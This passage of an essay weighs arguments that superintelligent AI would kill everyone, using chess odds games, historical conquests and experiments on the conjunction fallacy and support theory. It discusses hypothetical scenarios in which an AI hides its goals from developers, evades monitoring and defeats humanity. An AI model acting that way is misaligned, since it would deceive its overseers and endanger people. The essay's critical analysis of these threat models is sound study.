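The chess forecast is sound because players have a long record of games, the rules are fixed, everyone knows what counts as winning, and both sides start with equal forces. None of these conditions would hold to the same degree for an AI acting in the world. Some differences favour us and some favour the AI, but all should make us less sure of the result.

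A rating summarises past results, and no AI has yet fought humanity for control of the world. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) points out that they are worried about systems that don't exist yet. An AI's record at writing software or proving theorems is some evidence of its general ability, but we don't know how to convert it into a chance of winning a conflict. Even within chess, Leela's blitz record would have been a poor guide to its results in slow games.

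The fixed rules of chess limit what a superior player can do. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Because the world has no list of legal moves, defenders of the claim conclude that chess understates the danger. In one way they are right, since an AI could use methods we haven't thought of. But people could also do things that a chess player can't, such as cutting off the AI's electricity, changing the law halfway through, or asking other computers for help. The organisers of the Leela events excluded anyone who used an engine, but nobody would enforce that rule on people defending themselves. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the right comparison is with humans who have the best available tools.

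Chess players can also see every piece on the board, whereas an AI acting in the world would have to discover many facts by experiment. Grace points out that some knowledge exists only in habits and factories and may never have been written down. In the airport example, your friend can be an excellent planner and still miss your flight if a bridge has closed and the map doesn't show it.

The winning condition is a bigger problem for the argument. We know that a chess engine plays for checkmate, but we may not know an AI's goal. If a superior planner will achieve its goal, the argument gives us reason to expect extinction only if that goal requires it. An AI with a narrow, short-term goal might simply be very good at reaching it. Grace gives the example of a person who cares most about winning their current timed chess game, and so shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to get better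 at chess. Arbital answers part of this worry with instrumental convergence, which means that many different goals call for the same means, such as energy. We could then be more confident about an AI's strategy than about its goal. An AI that wants energy has a reason to compete with us for it, but whether competing means killing everyone depends on what else it wants and what it would lose in the fight.

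Extinction also requires more than victory. A chess player wins by trapping the king, even if most other pieces remain, but ÓhÉigeartaigh's conditions for extinction are closer to capturing every piece on the board. An opponent that is behind may also settle for less. The Leela bots will generally let a human repeat moves for a draw while they are still far down in material. An AI that wasn't sure of winning might have similar reasons to accept a compromise, at least for a while. It might only be waiting until it was stronger, as defenders will say, but that is another claim about its goals and patience.

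The starting forces may also be unequal, because companies own the computers that AI systems run on and people decide what those systems can connect to. The odds games show that a skilful enough player can win with a smaller force, but not that it always can. An engine with only its king left can't checkmate anyone, however high its rating. Nobody knows whether an AI on a closely watched computer would be more like a player missing a knight or a player with only a king.

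### The comparison with conquest

Many writers prefer to compare AI with an army. Yudkowsky and Soares, as quoted by Kraus, compare humanity in a fight with a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing today's weapons. The cavalry would lose whether or not they understood the weapons. Another version uses the European conquest of the Americas.

This comparison illustrates Vingean uncertainty better than chess does in one respect, because the losing side doesn't know the rules. A cavalry officer couldn't have listed the ways a modern army might kill him, and if he had studied every weapon he knew of and found that he could survive them all, he would have been badly mistaken to think he was safe. So the comparison does show that failing to think of a method isn't proof of safety.

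The claim that a superior opponent will find a way is weaker as a forecast. History includes many conquests, but people remember the successful ones better than the failures, and the successes had mixed causes. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with the help of many thousands of indigenous allies, after smallpox had already struck the city. Epidemics caused most of the deaths in the Americas, and most of the colonists who carried the diseases did not plan to kill people that way. The weaker side sometimes won when it could obtain better weapons, as Ethiopia did against an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

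Winning also meant something different for the conquerors. Most wanted land, labour or tribute, and they usually left survivors, often because survivors were useful. Defenders can fairly reply that an AI with good enough machines would have no use for human labour. But that reply gives the AI a motive the conquerors lacked, so the historical cases can't be evidence for it.

The main flaw in the comparison with a modern army is that it assumes the AI already has superior technology. A modern army already has its weapons, but a new AI would begin with the same technology as everyone else and would have to build any advantage while people could still interfere.

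Grace's account of human power explains why this is hard. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what millions of other people have discovered and built, and very little of it from his own intelligence. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Conquerors generally weren't cleverer than the people they defeated. They came from societies with better ships and guns, so conquest is evidence about the effects of a technological lead, and only indirectly about those of intelligence.

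Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could build up such a lead quickly. According to Kraus, they expect it to learn as much as possible from existing data and simulations, design its technology with enough margin to cope with what it doesn't know, and use its first experiments to make faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could give very large speed-ups, but doubts that a moderately superhuman system would find it easy to invent something like self-replicating microscopic factories. Grace's point also weakens as the system gets larger. She accepts that many AI systems working together could outdo a large number of people, and guesses that AI would absorb information and coordinate better than we do. The disagreement is mostly about how large the AI's lead is and how long it has had it.

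### Objections and replies

Critics often say that intelligence isn't the same as resources or access. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI might have little of any of them. Grace notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, that elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than their voters, and that elephants don't rule over gnats despite being more intelligent. Kraus adds practical barriers, such as better security at AI companies and biological laboratories, or cheap language models that read an AI's messages for signs of a plot. By the time a superintelligence arrived, there might also be billions of other capable AI systems, some of which might help us stop it.

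The evidence about IQ is weaker than it looks because differences between people are small compared with the gap defenders have in mind, and people with high IQs can't copy themselves in minutes or think thousands of times faster than their neighbours. An AI might also use its intelligence to acquire money and allies, as ambitious people do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we wouldn't know how to keep the rival AIs on our side, so those AIs might cooperate with one another and exclude us. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than they think, and needn't be perfect to prevent that. Despite these replies, his barriers still increase a superior planner's handicap, though they may not stop it, and the odds games suggest that a larger handicap can change who wins.

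A different worry is that some games can't be won by skill. A superintelligence could only draw at tic-tac-toe against a competent player. Arbital concedes that Vingean uncertainty can break down in a domain this simple and closed, where we may already know the best play. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom", and says that tasks can lack it for other reasons. A fork, for example, is about as good as it can be. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny unknown differences grow until prediction fails, so an AI probably couldn't forecast much further ahead than we can.

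Defenders can reply that taking over the world is nothing like tic-tac-toe, and that in a contest it is often enough to be better than the opponent. Grace herself guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, though she doesn't think it obvious. But a plan to take over the world would combine different kinds of tasks. Extra intelligence might help a great deal in designing a device, but very little in predicting how eight billion people would react to its effects. A covert scenario could need both, and then the task with less headroom would limit how well the plan could work.

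Physical limits apply to everyone, including a superintelligence. *We'd Lose*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists this among the objections that the book answers, and defenders of the claim don't dispute the premise. Their case needs only one workable route within the laws of physics, and human technology is unlikely to have reached every limit. This is a good reply to the general claim that physics makes us safe, but it doesn't support a particular mechanism that physics rules out, because intelligence doesn't make an impossible machine possible.

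I think the strongest objection to this claim is that appealing to unknown methods with no limit could support almost any conclusion.

If someone points out that there is no sign of hostile aliens, a believer can answer that aliens so advanced would know how to hide, and can answer every later objection the same way. If "it would find a way" is a good reply to objections about AI, it seems to be an equally good reply to objections about aliens.

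Defenders can point out that companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, whereas we have no particular reason to expect aliens to arrive. This answers half of the objection, because it gives us grounds to expect the opponent, but it doesn't limit what the opponent could do once it existed. The chess forecast does have such a limit. It gives the weaker player some chance, which grows with the handicap, and nobody thinks that a strong enough engine could checkmate with a lone king.

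A reader can test the argument by changing the circumstances and asking whether the defender's confidence changes. Suppose the AI has no internet connection, people check everything it writes, and other systems monitor it for signs of a plot. If the defender becomes less confident, the claim is a forecast about skill under constraints, and the two sides can discuss how much each constraint would hinder the AI. A defender whose confidence stays the same needs to explain why none of the constraints matter. Without that explanation, "it would find a way" is an assumption that the AI can do anything rather than a conclusion about planning.

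The assumption can also be built into a definition. Yudkowsky and Soares use "superintelligence" for an AI that is "smarter than humanity collectively". This deals with Grace's point about the power of whole societies, because an AI that fit this definition would out-think a whole society. But if "far superior" comes to mean "able to defeat us in any circumstances", the argument is true by definition and leaves open whether any machine that someone might build would fit the description.

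### What the argument yields if it succeeds

At its best, the superior-opponent argument supports a conditional probability:

P(the AI succeeds | it is hostile, far superior and unconstrained)

"Hostile" includes an AI that is indifferent to us but whose goals conflict with our survival. "Unconstrained" means that it can get the resources and access its plans require. A reader who accepts the argument might reasonably put this probability at 0.9 or higher. The chance that AI will kill everyone also depends on how likely these conditions are to hold, which needs a separate estimate. The figure can also fall quickly when a condition is only partly true. Leela, though far above human level, scored 75% against some of the world's best grandmasters when it played without a rook and 41% against Xiong when it played without a queen.

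The argument that a superior opponent will find a way doesn't support any particular mechanism. You can be 99% sure of losing to a chess player rated 800 points above you and have no reason to expect a queen sacrifice. Someone who argues that a superior planner is unpredictable, and then says that it will poison the air, is contradicting themselves. If you are 95% sure that an unconstrained superintelligence would succeed, and you can think of twenty equally plausible methods of which it would use only one, each method has a probability of less than 5%. The probability is lower still once you allow for methods you haven't thought of.

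## Correcting for the persuasive effect of detail

If a superior opponent has many methods to choose from, it is unlikely to use any particular one. Yet a story about one method often persuades people who were unmoved by the general claim. Critics of covert scenarios attribute this to the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a detailed combination of events more probable than one of the events in it. But an author can avoid this error and still leave readers with an inflated estimate.

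### The Linda problem

The best-known demonstration comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination, and joined anti-nuclear protests. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option. The second option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

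The students seem to have judged resemblance instead of probability. Linda sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the bank teller sound more like her. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right. With the description, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely even when the other option said that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist. When the researchers asked which option people would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the feminist bank teller.

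Training helped only when people could compare the two statements. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error when they rated both statements side by side. But when each person saw only one statement, doctoral students in decision science did no better than beginners. Someone reading a story about AI usually sees only the detailed version, without the bare claim to compare it with.

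A motive can make an event seem more likely, just as a description of someone's personality can. Tversky and Kahneman told students about Mr P., a convicted smuggler under police investigation, and asked them to rank how likely the police were to reach various conclusions. One group's list included the possibility that he had killed an employee, and 23% ranked this above his being a drug addict. The other group's list said that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50% ranked that above drug addiction. Yet he can't be more likely to have killed an employee for that reason than to have killed one at all.

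### The test on professional forecasters

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both this suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland would happen that year. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

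The table gives the results, along with those for a second question asked of forecasters and a similar one asked of 245 students. The averages are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.

| Outcome | Who answered | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% (Russia invades Poland) |
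| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% (oil prices rise dramatically) |
| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% (a Californian earthquake causes it) |

Adding the invasion to the forecast multiplied the probability estimate by about 3.4, when it should have lowered the estimate or left it the same. Dividing the detailed estimate by 3.4 would only make it equal to the plain one. If half of the probability of a break in relations came from cases without an invasion, the detailed estimate should have been half the plain one, so it would need to be divided by nearly 7.

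The experiment doesn't show which group was wrong, however. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* (2007), an essay about this experiment, points out that the second group may have learned something from the question. If an invasion of Poland was the only likely cause of a break, and the first group hadn't thought of it, then the second group's higher estimate could be reasonable and the first group's too low. A story about AI can likewise show readers a route to extinction they had overlooked. That would be a good reason to raise their credence in extinction, but the probability of the story still can't exceed the total probability of extinction.

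Tversky and Kahneman have another explanation for the forecasters' answers. People can judge the probability of a break after an invasion more easily than the probability that both will happen. They propose that the high answer to the easier question raises the answer to the harder one. Covert scenarios have the same structure. If undetectable machines filled the air with poison, extinction would be very likely. A reader who imagines that moment may carry some of that confidence over to the whole story, including the part where an AI manages to build the machines.

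### The effect of imagining an event

People can also come to think an event is more likely just by imagining it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on this. In the first, conducted before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than did those who imagined Ford winning. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but imagining the season didn't affect predictions of the team's record.

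Some students in both experiments also had to explain the imagined event, but this made no further difference. Carroll therefore attributed the effect to availability, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), gives a fuller account. To imagine or explain something, people temporarily assume it is true and see how well it fits what they know. This changes what information they look for and how they weigh evidence, so other possibilities seem less likely.

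Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) report that merely naming a future outcome makes people think it more likely, and that the bias is particularly strong when people have to imagine or explain the outcome first. Tešić and Hahn say research has consistently found that providing people with an explanation for an event also increases their confidence in it. A covert scenario gives readers an outcome, an explanation and plenty to imagine, so it could raise their credence in extinction without giving them any evidence.

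These experiments were about elections and football, so we can't use them to work out the size of that rise for extinction. The football result also suggests that imagining an event may change one prediction without changing a closely related one. Some readers' estimates may also have been too low to begin with. Yudkowsky's chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) suggests that people tend to underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. A vivid story might partly correct for that. So we know that detail raises a reader's estimate, but not whether the estimate ends up too high.

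### The dispute over wording

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks Tversky and Kahneman made people look more irrational than they are. As Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, he argued that many supposed biases, including the conjunction fallacy, disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. He and Ralph Hertwig attributed much of the effect to language. In everyday speech "probable" can mean something like "plausible", and someone who finds the feminist bank teller more plausible hasn't made a mathematical mistake. A question about how many people out of 100 fit a description leaves less room for misunderstanding.

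Tversky and Kahneman had already found that frequencies help. They asked students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students made the error of giving a higher second estimate. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated the percentage of men over 55, and to 25% when they estimated the number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage. With both changes it fell to 11%.

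Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting people makes it easier to see that one group is inside the other, while Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that it mainly removes an ambiguity in the word "probable". That ambiguity doesn't easily explain the 65% error rate, because the question asked for percentages and didn't use the word. The Istanbul results are even harder to explain by wording. As Yudkowsky notes in *Conjunction Fallacy*, each group saw only one statement, so the first group had no reason to take its statement to mean a break in relations without an invasion.

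Researchers still disagree about whether the conjunction effect is a fallacy. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the fallacy had survived every experiment meant to explain it away, but Maguire, Moser and colleagues published *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* in 2018. This dispute may not matter much for judging AI scenarios, because both sides accept the rule of probability and expect people to follow it better when they count cases. A reader can therefore count cases whichever side is right.

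### What ten steps do to a story

The rule for "and" shows how much less probable a story becomes as steps are added. The steps below make up a generic covert scenario. Each has an invented probability of 0.8, assuming all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds an AI far more capable than people | 0.8 | 0.80 |
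| Its goals conflict with our survival | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| It hides this from its developers | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| It gets the use of a laboratory | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Physics allows the device it has in mind | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| It gets the device to work | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| It makes enough of them | 0.8 | 0.21 |
| Nobody notices in time | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| The devices reach people everywhere | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| No group of survivors lasts | 0.8 | 0.11 |

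The probability of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, so it would fail about nine times in ten even though each step sounds fairly likely. This result is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. It would be 0.35 if each step had a probability of 0.9, and about one in a thousand if each had 0.5. For the story to be more likely than not, the steps would have to average more than about 0.93.

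If the author adds that everyone dies on the same day, which has a probability of 0.5 given the rest, the total probability falls from 0.11 to about 0.05. A detail leaves the total unchanged only if it is certain given the rest, such as that people breathe air.

Requiring secrecy also lowers a story's probability, although it can seem to strengthen the story by answering the objection that people would fight back. In the table, the AI has to hide its goals from its developers and then escape notice while it makes the devices. Without those two steps, the total would be about 0.17 if the other probabilities stayed the same, though they might not, since people who noticed the AI would try to stop it. Tversky and Kahneman describe a lawyer who fills gaps in a case with guesses about motive or method. These guesses may make the case more coherent and convincing, but they can only make it less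 probable.

Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also mislead sceptics. In *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticises the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and put his chance at 2%, which implies an average of about 0.52 for each stage. Trump won. One result doesn't prove that 2% was too low, but a sceptic can make almost anything look negligible by dividing it into enough stages and forgetting that success at one stage can make success at the next more likely. A candidate who had survived four stages would be much stronger than he had seemed at the start, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be higher. Similarly, an AI that had hidden its goals and got the use of a laboratory would already have shown considerable ability.

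The 0.11 is also only the probability of this particular story, and there may be other routes to extinction.

### Yudkowsky's warning to futurists

Yudkowsky warned about added detail long before he published the nanotechnology example in *AGI Ruin*. In *Burdensome Details*, he asks what the forecasters in Istanbul could have done differently, given that none of them saw both statements. He answers that the word "and" should have alarmed them, and that they should have cut their estimates by "a factor of four, at least". He then imagines a futurist describing a slide into nanotechnological war that begins when China rejects an arms control agreement, and asks how the futurist knows it will be China. He wants people to question each detail separately, because support for one part of a story isn't support for the whole.

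Yudkowsky also suggests adding up improbability in bits. Each bit halves the probability, so a claim with four bits of improbability has a probability of 1 in 16. He uses a 1981 experiment in which 68% of people thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut funding to local governments than to support unwed mothers. Yudkowsky assigns one bit to the cut and four to the support, for a total of five bits, or 1 in 32. People who get this wrong seem to average the two claims, letting the believable one make up for the unbelievable one. In the ten-step story, each step adds about 0.32 bits, for a total of about 3.2.

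Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter discusses how this affects spending. It cites a study of business students about to travel to Bangkok. On average, those offered terrorism insurance for the flight home would pay $17.19, those offered it for the flights in both directions would pay $13.90, and those offered it for the whole trip would pay $7.44. Yudkowsky worries that the public might similarly pay more for diplomacy to stop China starting a nanotechnological war than for a defence against nanotechnological attack by anyone, although the defence would be more useful.

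Yudkowsky applies the same warning to reassurance. Someone might give five reasons why a technology is safe, when the failure of any one of them could be fatal. If each has a 0.9 chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is only 0.59. Each added reason is another thing that could go wrong, even though a longer list sounds more reassuring. A longer list would be better if any one of the reasons were enough to keep us safe. Before taking comfort from a sceptic's list, it is worth checking whether safety depends on every reason holding or on just one.

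### Whether authors commit the fallacy

An author commits the conjunction fallacy only by treating the story as more probable than the general claim. Yudkowsky and Soares don't do this, since they concede that Sable's exact path is improbable, and neither does anyone who offers a scenario purely as an example. Another commenter on *Burdensome Details* says that detailed futures usually mean "something like this will happen". *Frankenstein* has practically no chance of coming true as written, but it conveys its point about reckless experiments better than a general statement would. The commenter adds that some people will mistake the fictional details for the claim itself.

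Even Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible, which is roughly what an illustration and an existence proof do. They object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities. That objection would apply to an author who told the ten-step story and then gave it even odds, unless they could defend an average probability of 0.93 per step.

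So the accusation fails against the more careful authors, but their readers can still be misled. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 in extinction from AI, reads about the poisoned air, and moves to 0.2 without having learned anything new. If they still think the story is much less probable than the general claim, they haven't committed the conjunction fallacy, and checking for it wouldn't reveal the unjustified increase.

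A disclaimer may not prevent this. Carroll's students knew they were only imagining an election result, but imagining it still affected their predictions. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which a warning also did little to reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable once you know it happened. Among people who knew that a flood had happened, 57% judged a city negligent for not preparing, compared with 56% of those whom the researchers had also explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias.

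### Estimating the general claim first

The simplest precaution is to write down your credence in the general claim before you read the story. After reading it, you can estimate the probability of each detail separately and count the cases in which all the details would hold, instead of judging the story as a whole.

Suppose a reader imagines 1,000 possible futures and guesses that AI kills everyone in 100 of them, by whatever means. She then reads the story about poisoned air and feels the number should be 200. To check, she works through the story one detail at a time. She thinks a hostile AI gets the freedom to act in 200 of the 1,000 futures. In 40 of those, devices like the ones in the story are possible and the AI can build them. In 10 of those 40, it prefers them to its other options. In 5 of those 10, nobody notices in time and everyone dies.

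The story therefore accounts for 5 futures in 1,000. If her first estimate already allowed for strange methods, it should stay at 100. If she had left this method out entirely, the story justifies raising it to 105 at most. To raise it further, she needs a reason she can state, such as a newly learned fact about chemistry that also makes other routes easier.

People who have read many of these stories can't make a fresh estimate, but they can ask someone who hasn't read any. They can also use Koehler's explanation to test themselves, by spending equal time imagining a future in which the same AI gets caught or its device never works. If their credence in extinction then drops sharply, much of it probably came from imagining extinction.

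## Allowing for routes that nobody has listed

Writing down a credence before reading any stories guards against inflation, but that first estimate may be too low. Someone estimating how likely AI is to kill everyone will probably think of a few ways it could happen and leave out any others. Defenders often accuse critics of this mistake. They make a disjunctive argument, that an outcome is likely because many different routes lead to it, and they say that a critic who refutes one route forgets how many remain. Experiments show that people do neglect what is missing from a list, but how much the missing routes add to the total depends on how the routes are related.

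### A car that won't start

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that begin with a failure and branch out into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people read one for a car that fails to start. The full tree had seven main branches: battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics estimated how many of 100 imagined cases of a car not starting belonged to each branch. A second group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

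Removing a branch from the diagram doesn't stop the faults it covers from happening, so the second group should have moved all the missing cases into "all other problems". They moved only about half. As an invented example, suppose the first group gave 40 cases to the three branches that the second group didn't see, and 8 to "all other problems". The second group should then have given 48 cases to "all other problems", but would have given it only 28. The other 20 would have gone to the branches still on the page, making those causes look more common than they were.

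People who weren't mechanics neglected the missing branches even more than mechanics did. That is worrying for estimates of extinction risk from AI, because nobody has experience of AI causing extinction comparable to a mechanic's experience of broken-down cars.

But the mechanics already knew that the car wouldn't start, and only had to divide the failures among causes. The closest equivalent for AI is to assume that it has killed everyone and ask how. The experiment suggests that we would then give too much credence to the methods we have heard of and too little to the rest. It doesn't show that our credence in extinction itself is too low, unless we reached that credence by adding up the methods we could think of.

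Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two. Readers may therefore give more credence to an author who lists poisoned air, poisoned water and poisoned soil than to one who lists poisoning, though the idea is the same.

### Small chances that add up

Even when people know about every route, they tend to underestimate the chance that at least one will work. In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of several such events. Their choices showed that they overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. In both cases, they judged the probability of the combination to be too close to the probabilities of its parts.

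If a cyclist has a 5% chance of a puncture on each trip, the chance of at least one puncture over 20 independent trips is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the chance of none is about 36%. Someone with the bias that Bar-Hillel found would estimate the chance of at least one puncture as too close to 5% and the chance of none as too close to 95%.

People revealed their judgments by choosing gambles, so the dispute over what "probable" means in everyday speech doesn't explain this result. The bias supports both sides of the argument about AI, because it leads people to overestimate the probability of a long story, as critics say, and to underestimate the probability that at least one of many separate dangers will occur, as defenders say. The cyclist's 64% is right only because the trips are independent, meaning that a puncture on one trip doesn't change the chance of a puncture on another.

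### Support theory

Unpacking means replacing a general description of an event with a list of the ways it could happen. Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler presented in *Support Theory* (1994), explains why this can change a judgment. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, called its support and written *s*. When people judge how likely A is, as opposed to B, their answer is:

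judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the ways that A could happen usually increases its support, s(A), even though the event is the same. Suppose "AI kills everyone" has a support of 1 for some reader and "people survive" has a support of 9, so she puts extinction at 10%. Someone then unpacks extinction for her into an engineered disease (0.8), a war (0.7) and anything else (0.5). Its support is now 2 in total, and her answer rises to 2/11, or 18%. If survival had instead been unpacked into AI progress stalling, developers succeeding at alignment and governments stepping in, its support might have doubled to 18, and her answer would have fallen to about 5%. Unpacking both in these ways would leave her answer at 10%.

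The numbers are invented, but *Support Theory* reports evidence that people judge an event more likely when it is unpacked and less likely when the alternative is. A book that describes many ways to die and mentions survival only as a general possibility will therefore tend to raise its readers' estimates of extinction risk, while a book that does the reverse will tend to lower them.

Reading a list of extinction routes can raise a reader's credence in extinction, and whether the reader should resist that change depends on its cause. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, describes an experiment about a criminal trial. One group judged the probability that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict. The other group judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", and gave higher answers. Some of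 them may have forgotten about hung juries until the question reminded them, in which case they were right to give a higher estimate. Others may have already known about hung juries and given them more weight only because the question mentioned them. Readers of a list of extinction routes can ask whether they had already allowed for each one. If they had, seeing it listed is no reason to change their credence.

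### Examples that lower an estimate

Naming an example can also make an event seem less likely. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, varied how typical the examples were. Typical examples made no difference to people's estimates, but atypical ones lowered them, and support theory in its original form can't explain that drop. In one case, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease".

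Their explanation is that people interpret a description narrowly. Someone who reads "a disease" thinks of the usual causes of death, such as cancer. Someone who reads the longer version thinks mostly about pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, and these examples replace the more common causes instead of adding to them.

An exotic example could have the same effect. Suppose a survey asks for the chance that AI will kill everyone "through secret sterilisation or in some other way". A person who would otherwise have thought of pandemics and weapons may think mainly about sterilisation, find it far-fetched, and give a low answer. Defenders who start with their strangest example may therefore make their conclusion seem less likely. This is consistent with Carroll's finding that imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely, because a few words in a question give the reader much less to imagine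 than a whole story does. Both effects could occur in the same reader, and these experiments can't show which would be larger for extinction.

The variety of the examples matters too. In four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis and colleagues compared lists of similar examples with lists of diverse ones. In one question, people judged how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". The diverse version replaced Budapest and Prague with Marseilles and Helsinki. Overall, people gave higher probabilities when the examples were diverse, even though the researchers had matched the examples for how typical and likely they were. In the pilot experiment, with 86 people, the average for questions with no examples fell between the averages for similar and diverse lists. So a list of four hidden poisons might raise a reader's estimate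 less than a list containing a poison, a war and a collapse of farming.

### Experts on the Cuban missile crisis

Experts make these errors too. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) describes experiments with professional observers of world politics. In some of them, experts judged how likely the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been to end peacefully, as it did, and how likely it had been to end more violently. When they considered specific violent endings one by one, they gave those endings more probability in total, and their probabilities for peace and for the violent alternatives added up to more than 1.

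Experts who held strong theories and liked settled explanations tended instead to reject the idea that history could easily have gone another way. Imagining alternatives can correct for this, but Tetlock and Lebow warn that experts who put more effort into it risk giving too much probability to too many scenarios. People who spend their careers thinking of ways AI could end the world could make a similar mistake. Their critics may resemble the experts who liked settled explanations.

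Anyone can check their own estimates for the inconsistency by listing outcomes that can't happen together, including survival, giving each a credence, and adding up the credences. If the total is above 1, at least one credence is too high, although this check can't identify which.

### Soares's case that ruin is disjunctive

Soares made the best-known disjunctive argument about AI in 2022, when he put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI in our lifetimes above 90%. People kept telling him that he seemed to expect catastrophe through an unlikely series of events. He replied that survival is the unlikely outcome because it requires many things to go right, including a technical solution to alignment, sensible conduct within the teams that build AI, and good coordination around the world. If failing at any one of these is enough for ruin, there are many routes to ruin.

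Suppose there are five such hurdles and humanity has a 0.6 chance of clearing each. If the hurdles are independent, the chance of clearing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

This looks like the multiple-stage fallacy that Yudkowsky accused Nate Silver of committing when he estimated Trump's chance of nomination, but applied to survival. Reluctance to use extreme probabilities makes it worse. Someone who won't give any step more than a 99% chance of success can't give a hundred-step plan more than 37%, and someone who won't give any independent route to ruin less than 1% can't put the total risk from a hundred such routes below 63%.

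Soares anticipated this objection. He agrees that the hurdles are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is, and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product. To see how much higher it could be, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that humanity is competent and clears each hurdle with probability 0.95, and a 0.7 chance that it is not and clears each with probability 0.45. The overall chance of clearing any one hurdle is still 0.6, but the chance of clearing all five is about 25%, three times the earlier figure.

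Adding more hurdles to the list can't justify Soares's confidence by itself. His confidence also depends on his belief that humanity is very unlikely to be competent. He cites the American government's response to COVID-19, including a ban on private testing early in the pandemic, as a sign of how the world would handle AI. Someone who expects governments and companies to do better with AI could accept everything else in his model and still reject the 90%. He also grants that some of the hurdles trade off, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination, and a hurdle that humanity can fail and still survive isn't a separate route to ruin.

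The forecaster Nuño Sempere has objected that people who call the risk disjunctive name few actual pathways. The objection is fair if a pathway means a way for people to die. Soares's hurdles are mostly ways to end up with a powerful AI that has the wrong goals. There may be many ways for that to happen, but the AI would still have to defeat us, and the defeat would have to result in extinction. All of his routes require that defeat, as do most covert scenarios. Listing more ways to reach it, or more things an AI could do afterwards, doesn't add a route that avoids it.

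### Twenty routes and a shared condition

Suppose someone lists twenty routes to extinction and gives each a 2% chance of happening. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

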